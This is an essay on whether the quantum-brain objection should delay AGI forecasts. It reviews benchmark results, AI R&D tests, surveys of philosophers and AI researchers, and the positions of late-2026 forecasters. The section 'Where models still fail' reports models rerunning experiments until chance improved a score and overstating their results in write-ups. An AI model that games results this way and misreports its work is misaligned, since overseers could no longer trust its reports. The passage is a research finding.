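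Other tests cover abilities where an objector might have expected AI to hit a ceiling. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a player works out what to do in unfamiliar interactive environments. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for that model. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

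The Remote Labor Index comes closer to paid work. It measures how often judges rate AI agents' work on real freelance projects as at least as good as a professional's. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced the index in October 2025, found that the best agent scored 2.5%. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and the older Claude Opus 5.5.

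Training also shows no sign of a stall. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 models. The figures measure each model's error in predicting the next piece of text in a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, before any training for particular tasks. This error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast. METR separately assessed Anthropic, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that AI progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no bottleneck ahead. Anthropic redacted much of the supporting evidence, so outsiders cannot check that estimate fully.

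Multiplying an L of 1.8 for each of the three main tests would give almost 6, but that overstates the evidence because the same models and the same improvements in training produced all three results. An L of about 3 is easier to defend. It lowers the sympathiser's weight to 1.6% and the undecided person's to 0.1%, so a weight of 1% is generous for anyone not already inclined to believe in quantum brains.

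L also depends on what the objector predicted. The proofs of 2026 showed that objectors who expected AI to stop short of original mathematics were wrong. No evidence yet contradicts those who expect it to stall only in the last few doublings of task length before a year-long project, because models have not reached that range.

### Where models still fail

Research is a good place to look for early signs of a ceiling on AI ability. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on graphics chips to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. The goal was to match the gain from a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method or had internet access.

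Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results. Newer models did better but still did not match the human method, which they had probably learned of from their training data.

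Models also fall short in tests of everyday office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR also had models design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

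Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that even the time horizons mislead, because OpenAI's and Google's records of their own staff's work show much shorter ones. Naam's ratios imply that, at an 80% success rate, models handle tasks of only about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, compared with 26.7 hours for a forecast-style estimate of the best model. Naam derived that estimate by converting scores on a general index of AI ability into time horizons, so it is not a METR measurement. It also covers the best model from any company, rather than the models that OpenAI and Google used themselves. When Naam compares like with like, the gap is still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

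The models do worst where the goal is vague and nobody can check the answer automatically. A defender of the quantum objection could say that these tasks need a kind of judgement that the brain's quantum process provides. But if AI had hit a ceiling, scores should stay flat while developers keep adding computing power and data, and they are still rising. In an earlier attempt to automate the work of one Epoch researcher, AI failed every task, and Owen and Bye say that current models do far better on their test than models would have a year ago.

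### Other reasons for a stall

Even a flat score would be weak evidence, because it could have simpler explanations. Much recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check each attempt, but badly for choosing a research direction, where it might take a year to find out whether the choice was right. Such work also has little training data, since people publish finished papers and code but rarely record the months of decisions behind them.

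Small errors also add up over a long task. If a model gets each hour of work right 95% of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it completes a 27-hour task only 25% of the time. At 99%, it completes the task 76% of the time. A model can therefore seem incapable of long projects when it is only slightly unreliable at short ones. Cost could also make models seem incapable of long projects, if companies stop them before they finish.

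Suppose progress on open-ended work stopped for three years. The chance of such a stall might be 50% if the objection is right and 20% if it is wrong, since shortages of data, feedback and reliability could also cause one. The stall would then multiply the odds that the objection is right by 2.5, raising a weight of 1% to about 2.5%. A stall that persisted after developers had fixed those shortages would be much stronger evidence for the objection.

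Objectors who fall back on a claim about consciousness would not accept any of these tests. L is 1 for their version of the objection, so test results never change its weight. But even if that version were certainly true, it would not change the dates in a forecast about ability. Only an objection that predicts some shortfall in performance is a reason to forecast general AI later, and continued improvement in machines is evidence against any such objection.

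### How past forecasts did

Sceptics about AI have often relied on a general expectation that some barrier must appear soon. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that this expectation had done badly. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

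| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
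| AI solves an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most of the other forecasters on both benchmarks and still fell far short.

The errors ran in both directions. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd's own forecast for AI companies' revenue may prove too high. Progress also fell short of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI begins to automate its own development very soon. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, measured progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised that to about 75%.

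A forecast by Cotra, who now works at METR, shows how hard it is to judge such errors early. In January 2026 she predicted that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March one model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she called her forecast much too conservative. But the November figure of 27 hours, which METR measured on a new set of tasks, is close to her original number.

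Todd's scoring is a limited test of the quantum objection. It covers only 18 months, none of its questions isolates quantum processes, and many of them concern benchmarks, which suit AI because a program can mark the answers. People who raise the objection often also argue that AI is about to stall and that something unusual about the brain must be the reason. The scoring does weigh against that argument, because AI has not stalled where most people expected it to.

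### Findings that should raise the weight

Neuroscience evidence could raise the weight much more than a stall in AI could, because it would bear directly on the links. The table uses the illustrative inputs above and sets each established link to 100%.

| What experiments establish | Sceptic | Undecided | Sympathiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.001% | 0.06% | 4.5% |
| Links 1 and 2: a lasting quantum state in living neurons | 0.05% | 0.4% | 7.2% |
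| Links 1 to 3: that state changes spiking | 0.5% | 2% | 12% |
| Links 1 to 4: general intelligence needs the change | 10% | 20% | 30% |

Physicists could establish links 1 and 2 by measuring an entanglement witness in living brain tissue and showing that the entangled state lasts for milliseconds or longer. That would multiply the weight an undecided person gives the objection by about seven, but the weight would still be below 1%.

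If swapping isotopes changed neurons' spikes because of the isotopes' spin and not their mass, that would establish link 3. If several laboratories got the same result from a preregistered design, the undecided person should move to about 2% or somewhat higher, because link 4 would also be more likely if cells use quantum states to control spikes.

The largest increase would come from evidence for link 4, namely that disturbing the quantum state leaves people awake, alert and able to perceive normally but makes them clearly worse at reasoning. That finding would raise the undecided person's weight from 2% to 20%, enough to move the median in the invented forecast by about three years. The AI record would still count against the objection, and an L of 3 would reduce the 20% to about 8%.

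Researchers would then have to identify what the process computes. If it were a kind of search, a classical machine could probably match it by running faster, and forecasters should again give the objection less weight. If the process solved problems that take a classical computer exponentially longer, link 5 would become likely, and forecasters would have good reason to give most of their probability to a long delay.

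## Views about the mind and disagreement over timelines

Published forecasts of general AI range from the next year or two to the next century. One possible explanation is that forecasters disagree about the mind. People who believe thought needs living cells, a soul or a quantum process might expect machines to stall, while those who believe thought is computation might expect them to catch up with humans. This explanation works only if beliefs about the mind imply something about what machines can do, and if forecasters base their dates on those beliefs.

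### What each view implies for machines

Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite a review that found more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. Kuhn (2024), in *A Landscape of Consciousness*, arranges such theories roughly from physicalist to non-physicalist, with quantum theories as one category among many. For a forecaster, most of this variety matters less than a distinction Penrose drew in *Shadows of the Mind*, where he listed four views:

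- **A.** Carrying out the right computation is enough to produce awareness.
- **B.** The brain's physical activity produces awareness. A computer can simulate that activity, but the simulation is not aware.
- **C.** The brain's physical activity produces awareness, and no computer can even simulate it properly.
- **D.** Science cannot explain awareness at all.

Penrose holds view C, the only one of the four that directly limits what a computer can do. Someone who holds view B can be certain that no computer will ever be conscious and still expect general AI next year.

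Physicalism, the view that the mind is entirely physical, is compatible with A, B and C. It leaves open whether consciousness depends on the brain's chemistry or only on how its parts interact. It also leaves open whether a computer can match the brain's abilities, because that depends on whether the relevant physics is computable.

Functionalists define a mental state by the job it does. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature protect the wound and want relief. They hold that a chip could do that job as well as a neuron, so a machine with the right internal organisation would be conscious. Producing the right answers is not enough, because a giant table with a stored reply to every question would have none of the internal states. A machine with the brain's organisation would also have its abilities, but functionalism does not guarantee that a computer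 can have that organisation, and Penrose would deny that it can.

Biological naturalism is John Searle's name for his view that brains cause consciousness much as stomachs cause digestion. In his "Chinese room" argument of 1980, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. The person's answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person understands nothing. Searle concludes that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding. His argument assumes from the start that the program can answer this well. Seth's version ties consciousness to life, and in particular to the brain's role in keeping the body alive. He too treats intelligence as separate from consciousness.

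Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi developed and Christof Koch defends, identifies consciousness with a physical system's power to affect itself as a whole. Its measure, Φ, compares the intact system with the same system cut at its weakest point. If the cut does not change how the system's states constrain its past and future, Φ is zero. A network whose signals run only from input to output has zero Φ because its later parts never affect its earlier ones.

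Such a network can still do whatever a network with loops does in a fixed number of steps. Suppose a looped unit combines its previous state h with a new input x at each step. After three steps its state is

h₃ = f(f(f(h₀, x₁), x₂), x₃)

and three copies of f in a row, with no loop, give the same result. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues used this as an objection to the theory, since it would make one of two systems conscious and the other not, although both behave identically. It also shows that a low Φ puts no limit on ability. Koch accepts the consequence. In *The Feeling of Life Itself* (2019) he argues that an ordinary computer would have almost no experience even if it simulated a whole brain, but he expects software to rival human intelligence in time. Hardware wired more like a brain might be conscious.

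Dualists hold that the mind, or at least conscious experience, is not physical, but they disagree about what machines could do or experience. Descartes thought a non-physical mind controls what people say, and in 1637 he predicted that no machine would ever arrange words to answer whatever somebody said to it, as even the dullest person can. Language models have refuted this claim about ability. David Chalmers defends a modern dualism in which laws of nature connect experience to functional organisation, so a silicon copy of a brain would be conscious. Other dualists think experience has no effects, in which case lacking it could not make a machine less able.

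| View | Can a computer be conscious? | Can a computer match human abilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | Left open | Yes, if the brain's physics is computable |
| Functionalism | Yes, with the right organisation | Yes, if that organisation is computable |
| Biological naturalism | No, or very unlikely | Yes |
| Integrated information theory | Hardly, on ordinary chips | Yes |
| Dualism in which the mind steers behaviour | Usually no | Perhaps not |
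| Dualism in which experience has no effects | Depends on the laws that link mind and matter | Yes |

### Arguments that machines will fall short

Some critics doubt that machines could match human abilities. Penrose bases his doubt on Gödel's theorem and an uncomputable process he proposes in physics, but he is the only well-known critic in this group who relies on quantum physics.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the assumption behind early AI that intelligence consists of applying explicit rules to explicit facts. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he pointed out that there is no natural limit to the facts that might matter. Someone betting on a horse race usually looks at the horse's record and the jockey, but a quarrel between the jockey and the owner could decide the race. A program would need rules for deciding which facts are relevant, then more rules for deciding when to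 apply those, and so on. He argued that people avoid this regress because they have bodies, needs and a lifetime of practice, which make what matters stand out to them.

Programs with hand-written rules did fail largely for this reason, but the argument applies less well to networks that learn from examples. In a later edition Dreyfus granted that neural networks avoid some of the problem, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they had similar bodies and needs. Language models have no body, yet they can now pick out what matters in a long document. His argument might still hold for physical skills or for judgement that depends on having something at stake, but no longer for intelligent work in general.

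In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that general AI is mathematically impossible. They say building it would require a mathematical model of the human mind and brain, since a computer can run only what mathematics can express. But they see the brain as a complex system, like the weather or an ecosystem, whose parts and interactions keep changing. It never returns to the same state, so no sample of its past behaviour represents its future behaviour. One of their main examples is conversation, in which each remark changes what the next one can mean. They conclude that no adequate model is possible.

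Much of this is plausible as a claim about predicting a particular brain. The argument is weaker when it moves from predicting a brain to matching its abilities. Nobody can predict exactly what a colleague will say next, yet another person can do the colleague's job. A machine only needs to produce a good reply, which is much easier than producing the reply a particular person would have given. The book appeared a few months before ChatGPT, and its chapter on why machines will not master human language has held up poorly.

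In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues accept that thinking may be computation but argue that producing a human-like mind by machine learning would take an infeasible amount of it. They imagine an engineer who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method to find a program that approximates human behaviour slightly better than chance. They prove that if an efficient method could always find such a program, it could also be used to solve NP-hard problems efficiently, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

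The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year that the proof covers any pattern of behaviour, including patterns with no regularity for a learner to exploit. Human behaviour is one particular pattern with a lot of structure. NP-hardness limits only the worst cases. Finding the shortest tour through a set of points is NP-hard, yet in 2006 researchers found a tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest. Guerzhoy adds that the proof would need to define "human-like" exactly and account for the built-in assumptions of each learning method. A quantum brain would not help van Rooij's case either, because most experts doubt that quantum computers can solve NP-hard problems efficiently.

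### What philosophers and consciousness researchers believe

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the largest survey of philosophers, conducted in autumn 2020. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 completed the survey, and about 1,000 answered its optional questions on consciousness and the Chinese room. The percentages below count everyone who accepted an answer or leaned towards it.

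| Question | Most common answer | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Is the mind physical? | Yes, 51.9% | No, 32.1% |
| What is consciousness? | Functionalism, 33.0% | Dualism, 22.0% |
| Does the Chinese room understand? | No, 67.1% | Yes, 17.8% |
| Are some current AI systems conscious? | No, 82.4% | Yes, 3.4% |
| Will some future AI systems be conscious? | Yes, 39.2% | No, 26.8% |

More philosophers accept conscious AI in the future than accept functionalism, so some of them probably have other reasons for accepting it. None of these questions concerned what machines will be able to do. For example, two-thirds deny that the Chinese room understands Chinese, but the room's Chinese is perfect by assumption.

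Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues (2022), in *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state*, asked 166 consciousness researchers about ten theories of consciousness, including quantum theories. The respondents had attended the field's main annual conference in 2018 or 2019, and about 39% were graduate students. Only 14.3% called quantum theories promising and 53.9% called them unpromising, and quantum theories had the worst average rating of the ten. Predictive processing, which treats perception as the brain's best guess about its input, did best, with 61.3% calling it promising. For integrated information theory, the figure was 44.9%.

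These figures may overstate support for the quantum objection. Francken and colleagues did not define "promising", and a researcher could find a quantum theory of experience promising without thinking that the brain performs computations that ordinary machines cannot. In the same sample, 67.1% thought that machines have or could have consciousness.

Francken and colleagues also found that people who expected a complete biophysical explanation of consciousness were more likely to think that machines could be conscious, with a rank correlation of 0.28. Squaring that gives about 8%, a rough measure of the variation the two answers share. A belief about the nature of consciousness therefore predicted little even about people's views on machine consciousness, a much more closely related subject than when general AI will arrive.

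Forecasts of conscious machines also differ from forecasts of capable ones. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters early that year about computers with subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such computers are possible in principle, a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. Most (89%) thought it unlikely that they would arrive before general AI. Caviola and Saad caution that this may reflect confidence that general AI is near and uncertainty about conscious machines, not a belief that consciousness has to come later. Their sample probably also overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously.

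A broader survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, covered AI researchers and the American public. Caviola and Saad report that the median respondent in each group gave 2050 as the date by which conscious AI is as likely as not to exist.

### How the wording of a question moves the date

The biggest survey of AI researchers shows that the date a researcher predicts for advanced AI may reveal little about their deeper beliefs. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report on an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

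| Question | Respondents | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |
| All occupations | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

The dates are 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap. They told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks, and they put questions on particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, only before the question about occupations.

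A smaller change in the question's wording also had a large effect. Some respondents named the year by which they thought general AI had a 50% chance of arriving, and others gave the probability that it would arrive by fixed years. The typical date was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. Grace and colleagues assigned the wordings at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views about the mind, and those views cannot explain the gap.

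Forecasts also change too quickly for views about the mind to explain them. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for all tasks moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047, and the date for all occupations moved 48 years closer. By contrast, among philosophers who answered both of Bourget and Chalmers' surveys, in 2009 and 2020, most answers shifted by less than two percentage points. AI researchers may be less settled in their philosophy, but thousands of them are unlikely to have revised their theory of mind in one year. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is a much simpler explanation. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that all five kinds of expert it reviewed have shortened their estimates in recent years.

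*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys of this kind may also over-represent researchers who are optimistic about AI, and that nobody has a track record of predicting general AI. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, which eases the concern about sampling but doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate.

### Studies of why forecasters disagree

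For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find out why the two sides disagreed. The participants spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing. Over that time, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

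Both groups expected powerful AI, though. Rosenberg and colleagues defined it as AI that surpasses human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median worried participant gave it 88%. The median sceptic's forecast therefore left at most a 10% chance for all obstacles combined that might prevent it this century, including any that a theory of mind could identify.

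The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues trace the gap to different views on how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant domain, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. They also found that the groups differed in general outlook. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, while the worried participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

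The study had 22 participants, most of them picked for their extreme views, so it can't show how common these reasons are. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reached a similar answer by using software to extract the arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast. It attributes most of the disagreement to causal models and predictions, not moral values. It also lists differing conceptions of intelligence among the causes, which is the closest either study comes to a view of the mind, though these conceptions concern ability.

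The institute now also runs a standing panel, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other specialists and the public. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. In one 2025 question, a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. The experts disagreed this widely even though the question was about observable performance and did not involve consciousness.

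The panel first answered a full question on general AI in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines general AI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

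An 80% chance by 2100 and a conditional median of 2050 imply about a 40% chance by 2050, so general AI becomes more likely than not around the late 2050s. The other 20% covers every reason the panel might not agree by 2100. Some experts may think general AI is impossible, while others may expect a war, a ban, high costs or a long dispute over whether a system qualifies.

### The missing measurement

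No published survey seems to have measured how well people's views about the mind predict their timelines for general AI. The closest is Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which asked 111 AI researchers and engineers to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. One statement was that AI systems, now or in the future, may have a welfare of their own that people should care about, which is close to a view about machine consciousness. Another was that general AI is too far away to worry about.

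| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems may have their own welfare | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce general AI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| General AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |

In Field's survey, safety researchers were the most open to AI welfare and the least inclined to think general AI is distant. That fits the idea that views about the mind shape timelines, but only about ten respondents, or 9% of the sample, were safety researchers, and many of them came from a single fellowship programme. People in one community read the same things and could have picked up both opinions there. Field's diagram of the strongest correlations between answers leaves out the statement about welfare. The survey's question on timelines also asked when people *want* general AI to be built,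 and only 10% of those invited replied.

A survey could test whether views about the mind help explain disagreement over timelines by questioning a random sample of AI researchers and forecasters. It would ask separately whether a computer could be conscious, whether a computer could match every human ability, and whether the brain relies on quantum processes. It would then ask when they expect a system defined only by what it can do, with the wording and the order of the sections assigned at random. It would also record other possible explanations for their forecasts, such as how fast they expect computing power to grow, how far they trust benchmarks, and where they trained. Training location matters because Grace and colleagues found that researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected general AI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. Differences in views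 about the mind might contribute to that gap, but nobody has tested this.

The sample would have to be large, because a survey of n people can easily produce a correlation of up to about 2/√n by chance. That is 0.19 for Field's 111 respondents and 0.05 for 1,500. Even a real correlation of 0.2 would account for only 4% of the variation in dates.

A correlation would also not show which belief came first, since someone impressed by recent AI may become a functionalist as a result. An experiment could help. Field asked respondents for their opinions before and after they read one of four randomly assigned short texts on AI. Researchers could do the same with a strong case for a quantum brain, or for the claim that only living things are conscious, and check whether people's AI timelines change.

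### What late-2026 forecasters disagree about

Until somebody does this, the best evidence is the reasons forecasters give. The positions below date from October and November 2026.

| Forecaster | What is to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, founder of Google DeepMind | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance before 2028 |
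| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, AI researcher | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Forecasts differ partly because people define AGI differently. Legg's forecast is for a system that can do what people can typically do, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Hassabis has a higher bar, and has suggested testing whether a system that knows only the physics of 1911 could work out general relativity, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. The two co-founders can therefore give different dates while expecting much the same progress. Both also lead a company that sells AI, and Todd found that what leaders of such companies promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen months.

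Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he explains that the speed of AI's advance in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. He revised his view of the trend in AI progress, and his argument concerns how quickly progress in one field might carry over to another.

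In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself past every human expert before 2029. In an earlier conversation with Patel, he argued that research needs experiments and chips as well as researchers, so many more AI researchers would soon run short of the other two. He also trusts benchmarks less than many forecasters do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contrasts him with Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, whose median forecast was around 2031 at the time. The two disagree mainly about how much rising benchmark scores reflect real progress. Epoch AI found that people who expected general AI by 2030 predicted the year's AI results about as well as people who expected it later, so the comparison did little to show which group was right.

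Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think its effects will arrive more slowly, because people and organisations take time to change. They also stress the growing gap between AI's performance on checkable work and on open-ended work. Someone could accept both Hassabis's date for the technology and their account of its effects.

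None of these reasons is about consciousness or quantum physics. Beliefs about the mind could still help explain who makes a forecast at all, even if they explain little of the difference between 2028 and 2040. Hassabis has discussed Penrose's ideas in interviews and said that the brain looks mostly classical to him. It would be hard to forecast general AI on ordinary computers within three years without believing something similar. People who think such AI is impossible, such as Landgrebe and Smith, do not publish a median date, so they are missing from any comparison of medians.
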